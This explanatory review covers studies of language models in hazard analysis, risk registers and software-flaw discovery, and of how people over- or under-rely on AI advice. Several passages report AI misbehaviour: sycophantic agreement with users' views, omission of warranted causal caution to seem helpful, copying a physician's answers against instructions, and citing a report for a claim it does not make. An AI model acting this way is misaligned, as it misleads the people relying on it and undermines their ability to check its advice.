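*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed studies of this question. It covers software that automatically plans radiotherapy, for which an earlier team of experts had listed 290 ways that something could go wrong. Medical physicists, quality engineers and software developers then used four language models to look for more. The models produced 190 candidates, of which 79 were new, 67 were duplicates and 44 were irrelevant or meaningless.

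The experts scored each new failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores. Only three of the 79 exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk. The highest score, 360 (8 × 5 × 9), was for staff skipping manual checks because they assume the software or a colleague has already done them.

The models helped experts find something important, but the count of 79 may be too high. The earlier experts had already listed the omission of necessary checks, but Nair and colleagues treat it as a separate failure because it had a different cause. Experts searching again without AI might also have found some of the same failures, but the study had no such comparison group. The study also did not report how many of the 290 earlier failures the models would have missed.

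In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) without human help, working from a diagram of the pipes and instruments. In a HAZOP, engineers go through an industrial plant section by section and ask what would happen if, say, the flow or pressure were too high. The models' worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to one by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid, so a worksheet can closely resemble an expert one even when most of its scenarios are invalid.

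*Improving risk registers with an AI assistant* (Westergård, 2025) is a smaller study of a company's risk register, the list of risks that an organisation keeps and updates.

| Study | AI's suggestions | Useful | Rejected or repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues | 190 failures | 42% new | 23% irrelevant or meaningless, 35% duplicates |
| Lee and colleagues | up to 34 scenarios per worksheet, on average | 19–37% valid | 63–81% not valid |
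| Westergård | 10 new risks | 3 accepted, 4 merged with others | 3 discarded |

Other studies also conclude that AI needs expert help. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini failed to use systems thinking when they carried out STPA alone, a serious failing because STPA is designed to study interactions. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* reports that a structured process with human checkpoints improved on an ordinary chatbot and saved experts time, but found a less complete set of hazards than experts working without AI. However, *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* concludes that a carefully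 designed combination of people and ChatGPT could outperform experts.

### Judging which hazards matter

Models seem to be worse at rating hazards than at listing them. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 car-industry cases in which a car accelerates or drives when it should not, and set aside 1,000 of them to test nine models. Safety engineers had described what could happen in each case and rated the danger. The car industry's standard combines severity, exposure and the driver's ability to keep control into a safety level, which determines how strict the safety requirements must be.

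The models were very good at listing who might be hurt, with a best score of 1.00 out of 1, but poor at explaining how the situation would lead to the accident, with a best score of 0.20. On the safety level, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. Two engineers reviewing the same cases agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made the most dangerous kind of error more common. The share of hazardous cases they placed in the lowest category, which needs no special safety measures, rose from 15 to 41 per cent. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

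In the radiotherapy study, the models erred in the other direction. Their average risk score was 110, compared with 36 from the experts, mainly because they rated failures as more severe and harder to detect. Since the models can err in either direction, an organisation cannot fix the ratings with a single correction, such as dividing every score by three.

These results are also a reason to check any probabilities that a model supplies for a Bayesian network. In the hospital example with a shared tank, raising the estimated chance of bad fuel from 2 to 6 per cent would almost triple the calculated risk of losing power.

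### How many hazards remain unfound?

Siddique points out that, before a system is in use, nobody can verify that its hazard list is complete. A computer can check every line of an AI's proof in cryptography, but it cannot check whether an AI's hazard list is complete because there is no complete list to compare it with. Experts do not provide one either, since five engineers who analyse the same system will draw five different fault trees.

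If experts and an AI list hazards independently, analysts can estimate how many both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the experts find 60 hazards, the AI finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The AI found half of the experts' hazards. If it was equally likely to find any hazard, it also found about half of all hazards, so the total is about 100. The two lists together contain 80, which leaves about 20 unfound.

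This estimate is too low if the experts and the AI tend to miss the same hazards. Using several models helps only partly, because models resemble one another. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five models separately listed the risks of using AI in lung procedures. All five ranked the AI's own errors and people's over-reliance on it as the top two areas. None ranked the loss of doctors' skills above third, although specialists in an earlier survey had made it their top priority for research.

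Asking a model for more hazards can also make its answers less accurate. In *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026), the share of correct answers fell as researchers queried a model more times for unsafe control actions. Further queries to check the answers removed some errors.

### Tidying a risk register

AI can also help shorten a list of risks. The company in Westergård's study had 58 risks in its register, many of them vague or overlapping. An AI assistant helped merge 30 of them into nine, remove eight and add six, which left 35. Staff found the new register clearer and more up to date, and the chief executive said that work that had taken two days now took minutes. But only seven or eight people answered each survey, and Westergård had built the assistant for the company, which sells risk management software.

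The assistant also made mistakes that a hurried reader could miss. It miscounted the risks, and it cited a real European report for a claim about customer relationships, which the report does not discuss. Westergård found that merging had not removed any relevant topic, but in a more technical risk register, merging could hide a shared cause, for example if "generator failure" replaced separate entries for engines and fuel.

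In an article in *Risk Analysis*, Stødle, Flage, Guikema and Aven examine how far AI can take over such work. The article covers three tasks, according to Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*: identifying consequences, describing uncertainty and managing knowledge. The hospital example shows why describing uncertainty is hard to automate. An estimate of a 2 per cent chance of bad fuel deserves more confidence if it comes from 500 fuel tests than if it is a guess, but the number looks the same in a fault tree.

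AI analysis is also limited when decisions depend on values. Westergård distinguishes decisions based only on calculated risks from those that also consider what the people affected want. A model can estimate how often a hospital will lose power, but it has no authority to decide how often is acceptable.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

Software provides the largest real test of AI as a hazard finder, because programmers can often confirm a flaw by running the code. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count gives 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Cisco researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026). People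 had missed many of these flaws for years, so AI does help find hazards that human analysts overlooked, at least in software.

Attackers use only a small share of published software flaws. VulnCheck says the share has stayed near 1.4 per cent, which would mean about 1,400 of the flaws published in 2026. If the share is stable, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total does. But Hinton reports that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent.

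Security teams therefore have to find the few flaws that matter. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that besides severity scores, teams need to know whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the organisation's own systems are exposed and how much damage an attack would do. Even a good filter leaves a lot of work. One that caught 90 per cent of the 1,400 exploited flaws and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the unexploited ones would flag about 11,100, of which only 1,260 would be exploited.

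Repairs can fall even further behind. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of the candidate flaws by 2 November and confirmed 94 per cent of them. But *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software.

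VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 new candidates since September but only 15 new fixes. At that pace, fixing the 4,866 would take more than 50 years. Maintainers also have to deal with reports they consider wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

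The ledger understates how much Glasswing has repaired. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger covers only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Outsiders cannot count those, so nobody can say how large the project's total backlog is.

Finding and fixing flaws can also help attackers. Greig reports in *Google* (2026) that Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI to compare software before and after an update, work out what flaw it fixed, and attack anyone who has not yet installed it. The researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

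Other fields could face the same backlog with fewer ways to clear it. Engineers cannot crash a power grid to test a suspected failure, and changing the relays at hundreds of power plants takes longer than sending out a software update. If an AI gave a grid operator 1,000 accident scenarios, the operator's safety team would need more than 12 working weeks just to assess them at half an hour each. Unless someone could rank the scenarios well beforehand, the team might not reach the most dangerous one until the last week.

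## Why do people follow wrong AI advice and reject right advice?

A safety team that needed 12 weeks to assess an AI's 1,000 accident scenarios would be tempted to let the AI rank them and read only the top of the list. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), such as by replacing a working relay that the AI had marked as faulty. It can also lead them to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission), such as a faulty relay that the AI had ranked near the bottom.

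The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Much of the recent evidence on both tendencies comes from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with an agreed diagnosis.

### Why people stop checking

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey explained automation bias in terms of attention. Checking a machine takes attention away from other work, and people who use a machine that is nearly always right learn to see checking as wasted effort. People relaxed their monitoring when they had several tasks to do at once. Both experts and novices did this, and simple practice did not stop it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and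 that it affects teams as well as individuals.

An example shows how this lets rare errors through. An AI classifies 10,000 accident sequences as dangerous or harmless. An analyst needs six minutes to check each classification, and a check always reveals any error. The table is based on the assumption that the analyst checks fewer classifications as errors become harder to find.

| AI's error rate | Errors | Checking time per error found | Share checked | Errors that get through |
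|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 hour | 90% | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 hours | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 hours | 5% | 9 or 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 1 per cent, it makes a tenth as many errors, but the number the analyst misses only halves. With the best AI, which is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time, an analyst who checks 500 answers has a 61 per cent chance of finding no errors (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Checking less is reasonable if all errors are equally serious, because the best AI still leaves the fewest errors undetected. But if it classified a catastrophe as harmless in one of its ten errors, the analyst has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

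*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up this kind of trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were incorrect. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was incorrect. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these results do not show how often a real system would mislead radiologists.

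The effort of checking AI advice also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer mistakes.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

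An AI can make checking easier by showing its sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use such an AI. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, then gives a language model's answer along with the passages it cites.

Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

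The physicians were right 70.8 per cent of the time alone and 82.6 per cent of the time with CORA. Thirty-seven improved, eight did equally well and one did worse. Over 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Whether they took CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported it:

| Situation | What the physician did | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
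|---|---|---|---|
| Only CORA was right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician was right | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When AI advice appeared to be supported, physicians were more likely to accept it if it was right, but much less likely to resist it if it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. Citing such a passage may be more dangerous than citing nothing, because it makes a wrong answer look verifiable.

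The fall from 92 to 34.8 per cent is based on only 48 decisions. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 79 to 100 per cent without apparent support and from 17 to 53 per cent with it. The physicians themselves judged whether the passages offered support, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to switch. No group reconsidered the questions without CORA, so a second look may explain some of the overall improvement.

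Relying on the citations was sensible on average. CORA's answers were right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question saw support for the answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Relying on the citations caused problems in the few cases where a wrong answer looked well supported.

The published counts also reveal a larger problem. They imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5 per cent, so the physicians achieved augmentation but not synergy. They gave 128 wrong final answers, which break down as follows:

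- In 61 cases, the physician kept a wrong answer although CORA was right.
- In 44, both had been wrong from the start.
- In 17, the physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong.
- In 6, the physician gave up a right answer that CORA had agreed with.

These physicians therefore got more than three times as many answers wrong by rejecting right advice as by giving in to wrong advice, although wrong advice that looks convincing is the more alarming danger. Even when no citation seemed to support CORA, it was right in 50 of the 75 cases where only CORA or the physician was right.

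### Do training and experience protect people?

Physicians trained in how AI works can still follow its wrong advice. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

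Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's original recommendations. The others received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group with errors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The group with errors also chose the right first diagnosis less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent.

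Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice in three cases rather than harm from the bad advice that replaced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that accuracy ratings for each recommendation raised scores by 7.6 points, so people can become more selective when they get information about the case they are judging.

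*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Time limits made these errors larger but not more frequent.

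Researchers often measure how far people follow numerical advice with the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, the AI says 60 and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice on average. In their own experiment, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's first estimate did. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but even then the expert's own estimate counted for slightly more. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

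Rosbach and colleagues describe this influence as anchoring, which means giving too much weight to information because it came first. But if the expert's and the AI's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the ideal weight for each is 0.5. Experts go wrong when they give a bad estimate the same weight as a good one, and an average weight does not show whether they do.

The problem may also be less visible in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not rule out that physicians occasionally deferred to the chatbot when it was wrong.

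### Why experts reject right advice

In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. They called this "algorithm aversion". The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that about 75 per cent of studies on the topic have found such aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. The clinicians in the seven datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed also kept many wrong answers when a stronger AI disagreed. This fits aversion better than a "dominance trap".

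Experts can have good reasons to resist AI advice. A radiologist may know that a patient has had a persistent cough, information that an AI given only the X-ray lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, updating their 2023 working paper) tested how well radiologists combine such knowledge with an AI's predictions. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, the image plus the patient's clinical history, the image plus the AI's predictions, and the image plus both.

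The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their diagnoses improved when the prediction was made with very high confidence and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also improved the diagnoses of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

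To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people update their beliefs. In simplified form, it is

final odds = (strength of the AI's evidence)ᵇ × (odds from the radiologist's own evidence)ᵈ

The odds of a disease are the chance that it is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the patient has the disease than if the patient does not. An ideal radiologist would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and would count only what the AI adds to the evidence they had already considered.

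The radiologists departed from this ideal in two ways. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own (*b* was less than *d*), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image. This is the double counting that Amin and colleagues analysed in theory.

These two faults can lead the same person to reject right advice and follow wrong advice. For example, a radiologist's own reading might give a 20 per cent chance of disease, or odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction is six times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The radiologist sets *b* to 0.5 and *d* to 1.

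| How the AI's evidence relates to the radiologist's | Strength of what it adds | Correct chance of disease | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 6 | 60% | 38% |
| Mostly the same shadow on the X-ray | 1.5 | 27% | 38% |

The radiologist estimates 38 per cent in both cases (0.25 × √6 = 0.61, and 0.61/1.61 = 0.38), because someone who ignores the overlap cannot tell them apart. The estimate is too low when the AI has found something new and too high when it has not. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the estimate exceeds 33 per cent will test the second patient unnecessarily, and one who sets the limit at 50 per cent will not order tests that the first patient needs.

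Agarwal and colleagues proved that underweighting the AI's advice loses some of its benefit but cannot by itself make the advice harmful. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's own can make decisions worse than they would have been without the AI, which explains why some diagnoses deteriorated. They conclude that unless radiologists can correct both faults, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

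The experiment has some limits. Agarwal and colleagues judged accuracy by the average opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave probabilities without reasons, and radiologists could not question it. Unfamiliarity with the AI probably does not fully explain the results, though, because the radiologists saw 50 examples of its output before they started.

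### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explanations could help people decide which AI advice to believe, but only if they lead people to accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones. Someone who accepts 60 per cent of an AI's right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones might, after reading fluent explanations, accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. That person would trust the AI more but be no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

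Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Xu and colleagues, who gave nearly 800 people a dermatology AI that could explain its reasoning in plain language. The explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13 per cent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 per cent when it was wrong. If these figures are percentage points, the explanations help lay people on average only when the AI is right more than 62 per cent of the time (21/34).

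The primary care physicians' accuracy did not fall even when the AI gave a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, but medical students were more easily misled. Xu suggests that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence. A language model can argue for a wrong answer as fluently as for a right one, so fluency alone is poor evidence that an answer is correct.

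Physicians were also more likely to defer to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) therefore treats deference as dependent on the user and the task rather than inevitable.

Citations can have the same effect as explanations. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reported trusting an AI's answers more when the answers came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. The experiment measured only what people said about their trust, but the physicians who used CORA changed their decisions when citations seemed convincing.

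### When the AI agrees with the user

Seeing the AI's answer first can distort a person's judgement, but a person who shares their own view first can distort the AI's answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to match the user's views at the expense of accuracy. It makes a second opinion from the AI less useful, because agreement no longer shows that the AI reached the same conclusion independently.

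If an engineer is right 70 per cent of the time about whether a relay setting is safe, an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the AI's agreement raises the chance that the engineer is right to 90 per cent. If the AI instead repeats the engineer's view half the time, regardless of the evidence, its agreement raises the chance only to 78 per cent. The AI also contradicts only 40 per cent of the engineer's mistakes, instead of 80 per cent. An engineer who does not know that the AI does this would still treat each agreement as strong confirmation.

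*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. When the models talked to a simulated patient instead of answering a single question, each model's accuracy changed by no more than six percentage points. When the simulated patients expressed biased views, the accuracy of all six fell markedly. Bengio and colleagues report that models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as confirming users' false beliefs, though they scored about as well as other models on standard tests.

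Models can also leave out doubts that would make their advice less welcome. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six scenarios about companies' use of AI. In each, two things were correlated but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. An analyst who finds that regions with more solar plants have more voltage alarms might face the same problem.

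When Okumura asked for academic scrutiny, 91.7 to 100 per cent of each model's responses avoided a causal conclusion and explained why. When Okumura asked for practical advice, only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent did. Only one of 200 responses to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale was this cautious.

Asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" restored it in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases, so they were evidently able to recognise the problem. But this request hints at the weakness, and a manager who has not already noticed it would have no reason to ask.

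### When nobody can check the answer soon

These experiments had a standard for judging the advice. Analysts of complex risks often have none, so they may never discover that they trusted an AI too much or too little. If an AI wrongly tells a grid operator that its relay settings are safe, years can pass before the right combination of events exposes the mistake. Until then, each year without a failure makes the decision not to check the settings seem sensible.

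Rejecting a correct warning can seem just as sensible. If an AI rightly warns of a high risk of a blackout, ten years may still pass without one. A manager who ignored the warning would probably conclude that the AI had exaggerated. People make the same mistake with human advice. Many Texan plant owners did not adopt the winter protection that investigators recommended after the 2011 freeze.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If this holds outside medicine, people would be most inclined to accept an AI's claims about complex interactions, which are among the hardest to check. They might also judge those claims by the details they can check. They could then reject a sound account of how one failure would lead to others because the AI miscounted the entries in a risk register, or trust its causal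 claims too much because its references are accurate.

Okumura similarly argues that people may keep basing decisions on a causal claim that never had enough evidence, without anyone testing it. If a company acts on a prediction and the effect goes in the opposite direction, people can in principle discover the error afterwards.

Errors of omission are even harder to study. Bengio and colleagues note that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people using older automated systems overlooked problems that the systems failed to flag. The CORA experiment could not measure this kind of error because the physicians who used CORA had an answer to accept or reject for every question. When a team reviews an AI's list of grid hazards, nothing prompts it to consider hazards the AI left out. The list may even discourage the team from looking further, much as the groups that saw Sonnet's candidate answers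 were less likely to find the right answer when Sonnet was wrong.

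## Which ways of dividing the work catch the most errors?

A team that might stop looking once it has read an AI's list of hazards could write its own list first. An organisation can also change what the person sees and who has the last word. Researchers have mostly studied five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who judges first | What the person sees | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second opinion | The person | The AI's answer, after writing down their own | The person |
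| AI as first opinion | The AI | The AI's answer, before forming their own | The person |
| Deferral | The AI | Only the cases on which the AI is unsure | The person on those cases, the AI on the rest |
| Prediction set | The AI | A short list of possible answers | The person |
| Fixed weighted average | Both, separately | Nothing from the AI | A formula |

Most experiments compare only one or two of these, and on different tasks, so their scores do not rank all five.

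### First opinion or second opinion?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. Seventy US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. Physicians in both arrangements used GPT-4 with special instructions.

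In the second-opinion group, physicians wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It gave its own analysis, then a comparison showing where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, with a critique of each diagnosis. Physicians could question it before keeping or revising their answers. In the first-opinion group, physicians pasted in only the case and read the AI's analysis before writing anything, and the comparison was optional.

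| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with AI as second opinion | 82% |
| Physicians with AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (median about 90%) |

Both arrangements achieved augmentation, but neither achieved synergy. The three-point gap between them could be chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher, with an interval from 1.1 to 16. A second opinion raised this part of the score in 36 per cent of cases and lowered it in 8 per cent.

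The AI tended to follow physicians who went first, despite instructions to ignore their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases where the physician went first and 3 per cent of cases where the AI went first. An organisation could avoid this by running the AI on the case in a separate session and adding the person's answer only afterwards.

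The structured comparison may matter more than the order. In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot hardly helped physicians. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their own trial to their workflow. But experience may explain part of the difference, because 32 per cent of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the later one.

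The best order may also depend on the kind of mistake the AI makes. In an essay in Time, a member of a Duke University team describes a tool that helped expert radiologists find subtle swelling and bleeding in brain scans but often flagged harmless blurs. The team concluded that radiologists should read each scan carefully before using the tool.

### Making people commit to a view

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting people so that they think a problem through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" have the same purpose.

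Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The forcing took three forms: people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

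| Measure | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on the questions the AI got right. That is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, for example when the AI has classified a dangerous accident sequence as harmless.

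People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to choose between designs. Forcing also takes time. In the diagnosis trial, after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, those who wrote their own answers first took about 12 minutes per case, a minute and a half longer than the other group.

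Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work. The task, assessing psychiatric violence risk, is much closer to risk analysis than choosing ingredients is.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Forcing requires more effort from people, whereas a good explanation can make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their first study, 340 people had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested an answer. Half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

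The highlighting made no difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a route through it, but checking a route through a large maze is much easier than solving it.

By the same reasoning, an AI that warns of a chain of relay failures should give the setting of each relay and the document it comes from. An engineer can look these up far faster than they could find the chain. If the AI reports that a grid has no dangerous chains, the engineer can't check that from a short explanation and would have to repeat the search. The mazes also suited explanations unusually well, because every wrong route contained a visible error.

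### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Deferral saves human effort for the cases where the AI is unsure. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when to use it. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true, and its probabilities are calibrated. Accepting its verdict is then right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the probability that a person who sees *x* decides correctly. The AI should decide whenever

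max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

If *x* is 0.95 and people who see that figure are right 90 per cent of the time, because some wrongly overrule the AI, the AI should decide. If *x* is 0.6 and people who see it are right 70 per cent of the time, people should make the decision.

The researchers measured *V*(*x*) in an online fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, then used it to design five policies and tested them in a second experiment. Each policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to people, along with the AI's probability. Nearly all the benefit came from sorting the cases rather than from having a person and the AI work on the same one. Hiding the AI's probability from people made no detectable difference, and even an ideal formula for combining it with each person's own probability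 would have added almost nothing.

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. People would still get a substantial, though much smaller, share of the cases, but people and the AI together would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

Deferral does nothing about mistakes that the AI makes confidently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested deferral on 952 questions, using GPT-5-mini and people without special expertise. The AI alone got 68.9 per cent right, the people alone 49.9 per cent, and the best deferral rule 69.3 per cent, a gain over the AI that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably identify those questions. On questions about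 detecting deception, its confidence was no better than a coin toss at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

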